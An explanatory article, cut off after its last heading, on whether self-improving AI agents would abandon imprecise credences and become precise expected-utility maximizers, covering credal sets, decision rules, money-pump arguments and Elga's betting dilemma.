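# Whether self-improving AI agents become precise expected-utility maximizers

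## The convergence claim and the terms it uses

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns each possible outcome a utility, which measures how good the outcome is, and a probability, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted total utility. Economists model buyers and investors this way, though philosophers dispute whether rationality requires it. In 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the theory to artificial intelligence (AI), predicting that almost any sufficiently powerful system able to redesign itself would end up choosing as the theory prescribes, whatever design its builders started with. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) wrote that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture he traced to John von Neumann's work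 on microeconomics.

Some AI safety researchers want agents that hold several models of the world and act cautiously, or ask a person, when the models disagree. Such an agent can assign an event a range of probabilities, whereas an ordinary expected-utility maximizer assigns it a single probability. If Omohundro is right, the agent would have a reason to replace the range with a single probability as it improved itself, and it might also lose its caution.

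### One probability or a range

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. For example, a software agent deciding whether to order hospital supplies from a new supplier might have a credence of 0.5 that the delivery will arrive on time. The rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* require that credences are never negative and that credences in a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1.

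The other agent runs several forecasting models whose estimates of the chance of an on-time delivery range from 0.3 to 0.7, and it has no reason to trust one over the others. Its beliefs form a credal set, a set of probability functions that together represent an agent's beliefs when no single function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one definite opinion. An agent is precise if it has one probability function and imprecise if its credal set contains more than one.

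The range of 0.3 to 0.7 contains information that a credence of 0.5 leaves out. After seeing a fair coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, a precise agent has credence 0.5 in heads, and it may well have the same credence for a coin it has never seen. An imprecise agent can have credence 0.5 for the familiar coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the unfamiliar one. Defenders of precision correctly point out that their agent also distinguishes the coins, because one more toss barely changes its credence about the familiar coin but changes its credence about the unfamiliar one a good deal. However, this gives the agent no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin. An imprecise agent can also turn down both sides of a bet, whereas a precise agent will always accept at least one, since a bet with expected value −e for one party has expected value e for the other.

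### Rules for choosing

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to measure it with lotteries. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst. The middling outcome then sits three quarters of the way up the scale. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The expected utility of an option a under a probability function p is

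EU(a, p) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, and u(a, s) is the utility of choosing a when s is the true state.

Let an order from the new supplier have utility 100 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late, and let the old supplier give 40 in either case. The precise agent computes 0.5 × 100 = 50 against 40 and orders from the new supplier. For the imprecise agent the new supplier's expected utility runs from 30 to 70, and it needs a further rule. Two common ones, for a credal set C, are:

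- The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call Gamma-maximin: choose the option a for which the minimum of EU(a, p), over all p in C, is highest.
- E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed: a is permissible if, for at least one p in C, EU(a, p) ≥ EU(b, p) for every available option b.

Under the worst-case rule, the agent compares 30 with 40 and stays with the old supplier. Under E-admissibility, it may choose either supplier, because the new one is better at any credence above 0.4 and the old one is better at any credence below that. A third rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single other option has higher expected utility under every member of C.

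These rules can conflict once there are three options. Suppose the hospital can also sign a standby contract worth 100 if the delivery is late and 0 if it is on time. At every credence, either the new supplier or the standby contract has an expected utility of at least 50, so the old supplier at 40 is never the best choice and is not E-admissible. Maximality still allows the old supplier, since neither alternative has a higher expected utility across the whole range, and the worst-case rule allows only the old supplier. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, applies these and several other rules to a different numerical example. When C has a single member, all three rules agree with maximizing expected utility, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

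### Ellsberg's urns

Many people also treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 balls. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn pays $100. Ellsberg asked people how they would bet, under what he admitted were "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Most did not care which colour they bet on within an urn, but for either colour, they preferred to bet on Urn II.

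No single credence fits those answers. Someone who prefers to bet on red from Urn II must have a credence below 0.5 in red from Urn I, and if they also prefer to bet on black from Urn II, their credence in black from Urn I must be below 0.5 too. These two credences sum to less than 1, but they should sum to exactly 1 because the ball must be red or black. The worst-case rule does produce these answers. If the credal set for red from Urn I runs from 0 to 1, the lowest expected payoff of either bet on that urn is $0, compared with $50 for Urn II. Ellsberg held that such behaviour is deliberate and orderly, and that a simple decision rule describes it.

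Economists call the preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe it as ubiquitous in the real world, though some experiments have found it to be rarer than economists usually suppose. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a rival explanation, which is that people suspect that whoever offers a bet has some advantage over them. A precise agent with that suspicion could also make Ellsberg's choices, so the choices alone do not prove that the chooser has a credal set.

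### Completeness and independence

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's ranking of lotteries matches a ranking by expected utility, for some utility function, if and only if it satisfies four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. The dispute over imprecise agents is about completeness and independence.

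Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The purchasing agent that follows E-admissibility neither prefers one of the two suppliers nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, raising the old supplier's utility from 40 to 41 would make it prefer the old supplier. It does not, because the new supplier is still better at every credence above 0.41.

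Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their ranking unchanged. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery giving B with probability q and C otherwise is at least as good as one giving A with probability q and C otherwise. An agent that follows the worst-case rule satisfies completeness, because every option has a lowest expected utility by which the agent can rank it, but the agent violates independence. The new supplier and the standby contract both have a lowest expected utility of 30, so the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose each is mixed, half and half, with the standby contract. The new supplier becomes a lottery worth 50 at every credence, because one half gains whatever the other loses as the credence changes. The standby contract mixed with itself is still worth only 30 at worst. The agent therefore prefers the first mixture, although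 independence requires it to remain indifferent.

Showing that incomplete preferences are harmless therefore does not justify violating independence, for example by following the worst-case rule, and vice versa.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

An agent that violates independence can plan one choice and later make another. Ellsberg's three-color urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, provides an example. Someone draws a ball and hides it. The agent first chooses between a certain utility of 50 and playing on. If it plays on and the ball is yellow, it immediately wins a utility of 100. If the ball is not yellow, the agent is told so and then bets on red or blue, again for 100.

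An agent that follows the worst-case rule and updates each member of its credal set on what it learns can change which bet it prefers during the game. Before the game, the plan "play on, then bet on blue" wins if the ball is blue or yellow. That has probability 2/3 whatever the proportion of blue to yellow, so the plan is worth about 67. The plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow and is worth about 33 at worst, so the agent prefers the blue plan. Once the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and the probability of blue between 0 and 2/3, so it prefers to bet on red, which has the higher worst-case probability.

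A naive agent plans to bet on blue but later switches to red. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would switch, so it treats playing on as a bet on red, worth about 33 at worst, and takes the certain 50 instead. A resolute agent plans at the start to bet on blue and sticks to that plan, even though it would pick red if it chose afresh, so it gets an option worth about 67. A precise agent that updates in the usual way never faces this problem, because its later choice agrees with its plan.

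The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory favors sophisticated choice, arguing that choosing against one's own present preferences hardly makes sense. It allows an exception if the later step is not really a free choice, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. An agent that can rewrite its own code could similarly write the bet on blue into its successor, the agent that results from the change.

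### The claim in four steps

Omohundro's reasoning, in outline, is that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources and has a motive to stop. Applied to an agent with a credal set, the claim needs four steps:

1. Incoherence has a cost. An agent with credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 and $30 for two tickets, of which exactly one pays $100. It loses $5 whatever happens.
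2. An imprecise agent bears that cost. The tickets do not establish this, since every member of a credal set obeys the rules that the ticket buyer breaks.
3. An agent able to redesign itself would remove the cost. It would have to notice the cost, and find the repair worth making.
4. The only way to remove the cost is to become precise. Resolute choice in the urn game looks like a counterexample, provided that the agent can bind itself.

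Omohundro qualified his prediction about redesign in two ways. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he said that a system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) defined the "drives" of advanced systems as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, so a designer who kept a system imprecise would not have refuted him. We don't know how much counteracting that would take or whether it would last.

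### Behaviour and what lies behind it

"Becoming an expected-utility maximizer" can mean two things. In as-if maximization, some probability function and some utility function would reproduce the agent's choices, whatever goes on inside it. The phrase can also mean that the agent holds one probability function internally. The theorem that Omohundro cites concerns behaviour, and in the talk he says that an agent must behave "as if" it maximizes expected utility under one probability distribution or be open to exploitation. He also expects systems to represent their utility functions explicitly, but he gives no matching argument that the probabilities must be explicit.

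It is hard to tell from a few choices whether an agent is precise. If a purchasing agent stays with the old supplier, it may be following the worst-case rule over the range 0.3 to 0.7, or it may be precise with a credence of 0.3. Offering it the standby contract in place of the old supplier would show which, because a precise agent would value the contract at 70 and sign, while a worst-case agent would value it at 30 and decline. An agent could also keep all its forecasting models but always act on their average, and it would look precise to every observer.

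Even a full mathematical description of an agent can fit both readings. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies AIXI, an idealized learning agent. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict the future only up to a point, which leaves some probability unassigned. Other researchers have sometimes interpreted this unassigned probability as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to interpret it as total ignorance and to treat AIXI's beliefs as imprecise.

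### What could drive convergence

An agent might inspect itself and choose to become precise. Competition might produce the same result without that choice, if imprecise agents lose resources to rivals and drop out. Omohundro discusses both and thinks self-inspection is the stronger force, because competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they currently exploit, whereas a system examining its own design would consider every weakness it could have.

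Training, or selection by other people, could also make an agent's preferences complete. Developers of language models commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and tune the model towards the answers that people prefer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the rater cannot report that two answers are incomparable, so she must rank them even when she has no preference ranking. They prove that when a person is forced to choose between incomparable options, the choices the system learns from will appear less than fully rational, because she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. If a model trained this way has complete preferences, its training may have produced them without the model detecting any disadvantage in incomplete preferences or trying to remove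 it.

Developers can also aim for imprecision. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that draws on credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies this theory to agents that learn from reward.

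## Money-pump arguments that incoherence wastes resources

Economists usually derive expected utility theory from axioms such as completeness and independence. Omohundro thought these axioms were a poor basis for predicting what AI systems will do, since a system that evolved in some complicated way may not satisfy them. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) argued instead from "vulnerabilities", his term for ways a system's resources can be used up without benefit to the system by its own standards. By resources he meant space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). More of them helps with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop wasting them. Philosophers test for such waste with money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own ranking.

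### Three ways to lose

Omohundro considered choices with certain outcomes, known probabilities, and unknown probabilities. When outcomes are certain, an agent can lose resources if its preferences form a cycle. His example is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. They would drive in a circle and end up where they started, wasting time and fuel.

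When probabilities are known, as at a roulette wheel, an agent can lose by mispricing a lottery. *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith, 2008) summarizes Omohundro's proof of this step. Suppose an agent values A at U(A) and B at U(B), but values a lottery that gives A with probability α and B otherwise at more than α × U(A) + (1 − α) × U(B). A bookmaker sells the agent the lottery, waits for the result, and buys back whichever prize the agent won. The bookmaker profits on average, and almost certainly profits over enough repetitions.

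The worst-case rule leads to this kind of mispricing. The purchasing agent values the new supplier's order and the standby contract at 30 units of utility each, but it values a coin toss between them at 50. A bookmaker can sell the agent that coin toss for 45, toss the coin, and offer to buy back whichever contract the agent wins for 31. The agent accepts because it values either contract at only 30. It has then lost 14, however the coin lands and whatever happens with the delivery.

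This works only on a naive agent. A sophisticated agent would foresee selling the contract for 31 and refuse to pay 45 for the ticket. A resolute agent would buy the ticket and keep the contract, paying 45 for something it values at 50.

When nobody knows the probabilities, as in a horse race, an agent can lose money by accepting bets that together cost more than they can pay out, like the two tickets that cost $105 and pay $100. To avoid such losses, an agent that names one price for each ticket must choose prices that obey the rules of probability. Omohundro assumes in his talk that the agent has one price. He mentions a driver who uses past experience to choose between two freeways, but not one whose experience supports a range of estimates.

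The purchasing agent would pay at most 30 for a ticket worth 100 if the delivery is on time. It would charge at least 70 to issue such a ticket and bear the risk of paying out. Those prices protect it from the ticket buyer's loss, but the philosopher Adam Elga designed another pair of bets for such agents.

### From weakness to repair

An animal can keep a weakness as long as its surroundings don't make that weakness harmful. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would remove that habit only among birds that lived around shiny bumpers. He argued that a self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in advance and fix them.

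In his 2008 talk, Omohundro also said he expected the repaired system to write out its utility function, because its future versions will want to modify themselves too. The system must state its present goals clearly if those later changes are to serve them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) described rational systems as an "attracting surface" for self-improving systems. As self-improving systems gain resources, they come closer to the best behaviour that those resources allow.

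This argument depends on whether every departure from expected utility is a vulnerability. The case that it is is good for cyclic preferences but much weaker for incomplete ones.

### Pumping an agent with cyclic preferences

Suppose an agent prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to a contract it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, and finally A for B and $1. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A again and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

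If the agent knows all three offers in advance, it can foresee that it would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $3 poorer. It prefers C to A, so it stops at C, having paid $1 for a contract it likes better than the one it started with.

But some pumps also work on an agent that looks ahead. Suppose the agent can take A immediately for a $1 fee or wait. If it waits, it can take B for free or wait again, and if it waits again, it chooses between C and A, also for free. Working backwards, the agent sees that it would choose C over A at the end. Since it prefers B to C, it would take B at the second step. Waiting at the start therefore leads to B, so if the agent prefers A to B even with the fee, it pays the $1. It could have had A for free by waiting twice and then choosing A. A resolute agent could follow that plan, but it would have to choose A at the end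 despite preferring C.

### Pumping an agent with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for incomplete preferences that takes only two swaps. The agent swaps A for B, which it cannot rank against A. It then swaps B for A-minus, a slightly worse version of A that it also cannot rank against B.

The purchasing agent that follows E-admissibility can make both swaps. Let A be a contract with the old supplier worth 41, A-minus a version of that contract worth 40, and B the order from the new supplier. The agent may swap A for B, because B is better at any probability above 0.41, and then swap B for A-minus, because A-minus is better at any probability below 0.40. It ends up with 40 when it could have kept 41.

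Unlike the cyclic agent, this agent never has to make a harmful trade, because its preferences permit both swaps without requiring either. If it tossed a coin at each step, it would end up with A-minus a quarter of the time. It could avoid A-minus entirely by refusing the second swap whenever it had made the first.

### What the theorems prove

AI safety researchers often cite established theorems as evidence that an agent must maximize expected utility or lose something. For example, *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as a classical "coherence theorem". The theorem ties expected utility to the four axioms and does not involve trades, rivals or losses. If an agent violates one of the axioms, no utility function reproduces its ranking, but showing that the agent loses anything requires a further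 argument.

Levine argues that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, so competition may eventually select for agents that appear to maximize some objective. This argument supports only transitivity, one of the four axioms of expected-utility theory. Levine also points out that developers train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward. That could produce a maximizer without anyone exploiting incoherent agents, though Levine warns that trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their goal.

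Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given. Leonard Savage's theorem, from the 1950s, starts instead from an agent's preferences among actions whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world. If those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, he can construct both a probability function and a utility function from them. This is closer to what Omohundro needs, but one of the axioms is completeness, which assumes that the agent can rank every pair of actions. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage proves nothing about what happens to agents that cannot.

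The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, does concern losses. A policy specifies an agent's action after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent may randomize, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability function that gives every state a positive probability.

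The theorem assumes that the agent can already rank the outcomes within each state, so it doesn't apply to an agent that cannot compare, say, a patient's comfort with a patient's safety. The purchasing agent meets this assumption because its utilities are definite and only its probabilities are indefinite. Ending up with 40 when 41 was available is dominated, and the theorem correctly rules it out.

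However, the theorem allows the probability function to differ from one decision problem to another. The purchasing agent acts like a precise agent with credence 0.3 when it stays with the old supplier instead of ordering from the new one, and like one with credence 0.7 when it turns down the standby contract in favour of the old supplier. No alternative dominates either choice on its own. If both choices concern the same delivery, they form a single problem, and one probability function has to fit both.

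### Thornley's objection

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent is liable to choose dominated options unless its preferences can be represented by a probability function and a utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems don't address domination, and the complete class theorem assumes a complete ranking. He also found a gap in Omohundro's derivation, which treats preferences without cycles as if they formed a complete ranking. Smith's summary likewise uses "transitive" and "acyclic" interchangeably.

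In the example of the old and new suppliers, the agent's preferences contain no cycle, but no utility function can represent them. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has no preference between B and either of them. A utility function would therefore have to give B the same utility as both A and A-minus, while giving A more utility than A-minus, which is impossible.

To avoid the pump for incomplete preferences, Thornley proposed that an agent never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, the agent has turned down A. It ranks A-minus below A, so it refuses to swap B for A-minus.

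Thornley argued that this rule never forces an agent to choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X in order to choose later between Y and Z. It would not do so if it ranked both below X. If it ranks Y below X, the rule tells it to choose Z, which would go against its preferences only if it ranked Z below Y. But then, by transitivity, it would also rank Z below X, and so it would not have turned down X.

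If the agent does not know what trades are coming, it might turn down X and later find that everything on offer is worse. Thornley attributes such a loss to the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. This seems fair, since a precise agent can also regret a trade after an unexpected offer. But the rule requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down. Two agents that both hold B may have to respond differently to an offer of A-minus if only one of them has turned down A.

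### Replies on behalf of completeness

Some of Thornley's critics thought it reasonable to assume completeness. The simplest argument for it is that an agent always has to choose something. But an agent with no preference between two options can choose arbitrarily, and it may keep doing so after one option improves slightly, as the purchasing agent does when the old supplier's offer rises from 40 to 41.

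Another reply is to describe the agent differently and prove a theorem about exploitation. Suppose that for any two situations, the agent names the amount it would pay to move from the first to the second, where a negative amount means it would want to be paid. If no round trip ever costs it money in total, its preferences cannot run in a circle. For example, if it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to go from C back to A. The theorem is correct, but it assumes complete preferences, because an agent that can put a single price on every move already has them.

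Critics have also argued, with some justification, that an agent following Thornley's rule will come to look as if its preferences were complete. Suppose the purchasing agent has an order with the new supplier and turns down offers from the old supplier at 50, 55 and 60. The rule now forbids it to accept less than 60 from the old supplier, so an observer might take it for a precise agent with a credence of at least 0.6. The complete class theorem gives a stronger result for a single series of trades that the agent knows in advance, showing that any undominated plan is one that some precise agent could have made.

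Even so, the range does not narrow to a single value. The purchasing agent may next trade its order for an offer of 62, let the old supplier raise that offer to 64, and then trade the 64 to get the order back. It has lost nothing and broken no rule. A precise agent with a fixed credence could not do the same, because it would have to value the order at both at most 62 and at least 64.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

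In a 2022 book, Johan Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments at length and uses them to argue that rationality requires satisfying the axioms. His arguments for the axioms other than completeness assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so someone who rejects completeness can resist those arguments too. An agent that follows the worst-case rule can't resist them this way, because it ranks every option and so satisfies completeness. The pump in which it bought a ticket for 45 works because the agent violates independence.

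An agent could be irrational by Gustafsson's standard and still be common. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, therefore treats the matter as one of prediction. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do creative, scientific, economic and political work at a level roughly comparable to people. Bales rejects three claims:

- Exploitation arguments can justify each of the four axioms.
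- AGI will not be exploitable.
- Knowing that AGI acts as if it maximizes expected utility would help us predict what it does.

The first claim fails because nobody has found an exploitation argument for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would always take B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. A trader could charge it a penny to remove a 10% chance of C, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be a bad bargain, but the agent gets something it wants, so it isn't guaranteed to lose. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if "preference" means only how an agent is disposed to choose. Thornley asks instead whether AGI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility.

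The second claim rests on the effort that people will put into making AGI capable. Developers will improve their systems, weak systems will fail in the market, and AI will help to build better AI. Bales relies on these pressures because he is unsure that AGI would modify itself to avoid exploitation in the way Omohundro expected. These pressures may well make a system less exploitable, but Bales doubts that they would remove exploitability. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each member's own preferences are consistent. Presumably the boards survive because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

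Greater intelligence might even make preferences less consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. He does not consider this evidence decisive, and experiments on language models test the idea more directly.

Making an agent consistent also takes effort and computation. A developer could put the same effort into making the system better at finance, which might protect its money more effectively. An agent that describes the world in fine detail can only approximate expected-utility maximization, because exact maximization takes too much computation. Levine raises the same difficulty about the classical theory.

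Bales adds that an AGI with cyclic preferences may have reason not to build a successor with transitive ones. If the AGI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the successor must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C, even though the original AGI prefers C.

The same loss can arise for an agent that follows the worst-case rule. If the purchasing agent replaced itself with a precise successor whose credence was 0.5, the successor would order from the new supplier. The original agent values that order at 30, below the 40 it assigns to the old supplier. A successor with credence 0.35 would stay with the old supplier, but it would value the standby contract at 65 and sign it. The original agent would value that contract at 30 and decline. Any single credence makes the successor less cautious than the original about at least one of the two contracts.

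Bales answers the third claim by arguing that we can describe any behaviour as expected-utility maximization if we choose the utilities to suit. Someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. They look like the victim of a money pump, but perhaps they wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. We therefore learn nothing from being told that an AGI maximizes expected utility unless we know something about what it values. Bales notes that the same goes for probabilities. This matters for cautious agents, because if we can attribute any credences to them, we can explain almost any refusal to act as the choice of a pessimist with precise credences.

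### When the exploiter never comes

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove weaknesses that nobody was exploiting yet. Bales replies that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation brings no benefit. A trader would have to know the purchasing agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right contracts to offer in order to money-pump it. Such a trader could often exploit the agent in some other way, by lying to it, threatening it or using better knowledge of the market, and expected-utility maximizers are vulnerable to all of these too.

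An agent can also lose without an exploiter if ordinary events present the wrong choices in the wrong order, as with the bird and the bumper. That gives it a reason to fix the weaknesses that such events are likely to expose. Bales accepts a prediction of this kind, that pressure will push AGI towards unexploitable behaviour, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

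How far an agent should go in repairing its incoherence depends on the cost of the repair, as Omohundro acknowledged. The bookmaker's trick costs the purchasing agent 14. If the repair costs 1, it is worth making only when the chance of meeting such a bookmaker is above 1 in 14. That chance may be higher for software than for people, since an adversary might obtain the agent's source code. Bales mentions this possibility but does not explore it. An adversary with a working copy of the agent could privately test thousands of trades on it, then offer the agent one that works.

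An agent facing that threat would have good reason to make itself hard to pump, but it would not have to become precise. The purchasing agent could bind itself to keep whichever contract the coin toss gave it, so the bookmaker could not buy that contract back at 31.

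## Betting sequences against an agent with a credal set

An agent that can turn down both sides of a bet avoids the ticket buyer's loss, but it may also turn down a guaranteed profit. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses such a case to argue that perfectly rational agents are always precise. If he is right, imprecision is a disadvantage even for an agent that nobody tries to cheat.

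### A certain $5

Elga's two bets concern some proposition H, for example that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

Taking both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both, and it decides about B immediately after deciding about A. It learns nothing about H in between, and each extra dollar is worth the same to it. Elga claims only that a perfectly rational agent takes at least one of the bets. He doesn't claim that it must take both, since someone nearly sure of rain would do better to take B alone.

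Every precise agent will accept at least one of the two bets. If its credence in H is p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, and values between 0.4 and 0.6 meet both.

Now suppose the agent has a credal set in which the probability of H runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

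| Bets accepted | Expected value at credence p | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $5 | $5 |
| A only | 15 − 25p | −$5 (at 0.8) |
| B only | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 (at 0.1) |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

The worst-case rule rejects either bet when it is offered alone, so an agent that applied the rule to each bet separately would reject both and miss the $5. A precise agent can safely consider the bets one at a time, because their expected values add up to $5 at every credence. The lowest expected values do not add up to $5, because they come from different members of the credal set.

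### Elga's dilemma

E-admissibility permits the agent to reject both bets, because bet A has negative expected value at credence 0.8 and bet B has negative expected value at 0.1. Isaac Levi accepted this result, holding that an agent need not use the same probability function for both decisions. Elga finds the result absurd, though he admits that he has no argument beyond asking readers to imagine someone who rejects both bets.

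Other rules forbid rejecting both. Under the simplest, the agent bets according to the midpoint of its range, here 0.45, and so takes both bets. But a ticket that pays $100 if H is true must then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin to fix a credence, it is also too thin to fix a price. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) adds the philosopher Sarah Moss's finding that the midpoint rule can lead to bets that no precise agent would make. Suppose exactly one of three suppliers will win a contract, and the agent's range for each is 0 to 1. The agent values a $100 ticket on each supplier at $50, for a total of $150, although the three tickets together will pay only $100.

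The agent could instead narrow its range whenever it acts. Rejecting bet A makes sense only at credences of 0.6 or more, so an agent that rejected it would discard all lower credences and then accept bet B. Elga replies that rejecting a bet gives the agent no evidence about the weather. By the same rule, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident that it would rain. Repeated narrowing would push the agent towards a single credence, as Omohundro's claim requires, but that credence would depend on which bets the agent faced first.

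Alternatively, the agent could keep its range of credences, plan to accept B if it rejects A, and follow through. Elga tests this on Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of credences for rain. He compares a situation in which she is offered B after rejecting A with one in which she was never offered A. Her beliefs about rain and the monetary consequences of each choice are the same in both, so Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in the first situation and leave her free to reject it in the second. He thinks the plan gives her no reason to accept B if she doesn't mind breaking it. He raises the same objection to a rule that allows each rejection by itself but condemns the sequence.

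Under Elga's argument, a defender of imprecision must therefore accept either that the agent may turn down a certain $5 or that its choice about B has to depend on a past choice that no longer affects anything it cares about.

### An agent that looks ahead

Elga originally counted the worst-case rule among those that let an agent reject both bets. He withdrew that claim in the errata, crediting the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness*. If the agent reasons backwards, it first considers what it would do about B. Once it has accepted A, accepting B gives it $5, while rejecting B leaves it with a bet worth −$5 at worst, so it would accept B. If it has rejected A, it would reject B too, because B alone is worth −$7.50 at worst. Accepting A therefore leads to $5 and rejecting it leads to nothing, so the agent accepts both bets.

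This agent also treats Sally's two situations alike, because it rejects B after rejecting A, just as it would if nobody had offered A. It accepts B only when it already holds A. Mahtani (2016) points out in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that holding A changes the agent's position in a way that matters to it, since B is risky alone but safe together with A.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that an agent following the worst-case rule never rejects both bets, whatever its credal set. He assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs, expects to choose rationally and remember its first choice, and is sure that it will be offered B and that its beliefs about H will not change. If its lowest credence in H is above 0.4, it will accept B after rejecting A. Otherwise, it will accept A, because the lowest expected value of accepting A is at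 least 5, while that of rejecting A is at most 0.

Chandler also shows that an agent following E-admissibility may reject both bets even if it looks ahead. The agent can't predict whether it will accept B, because its rule permits either answer. With Elga's range, suppose it gives itself a 1/2 chance of accepting B whatever it does about A. At credence 0.8, accepting A then lowers its expected value by $5, so it may reject A. When offered B, it may reject that too, because B has negative expected value at credence 0.1.

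Even so, Chandler doubts that the agent is irrational. An agent following either the worst-case rule or E-admissibility would choose both bets over nothing if offered them as a package. But here the agent decides about A and then about B, so it never gets to choose directly between both and neither.

Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences can't predict their own bets. Someone unsure whether it will rain in London on a distant New Year's Day might pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does, and refuse the same ticket five minutes later. She thinks such instability is typical of imprecise credences, so a rule that makes every bet predictable misdescribes the people who have them. The objection is weaker for software, because an agent whose code applies the worst-case rule can run that code in advance to find out what it would do.

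The agent doesn't need to be certain that it will accept B. Suppose it would reject B after rejecting A, and would accept B with probability q after accepting A, whether or not H is true. The lowest expected value of accepting A is then 5q − 5(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above 1/2.

### Giving up independence or ordering

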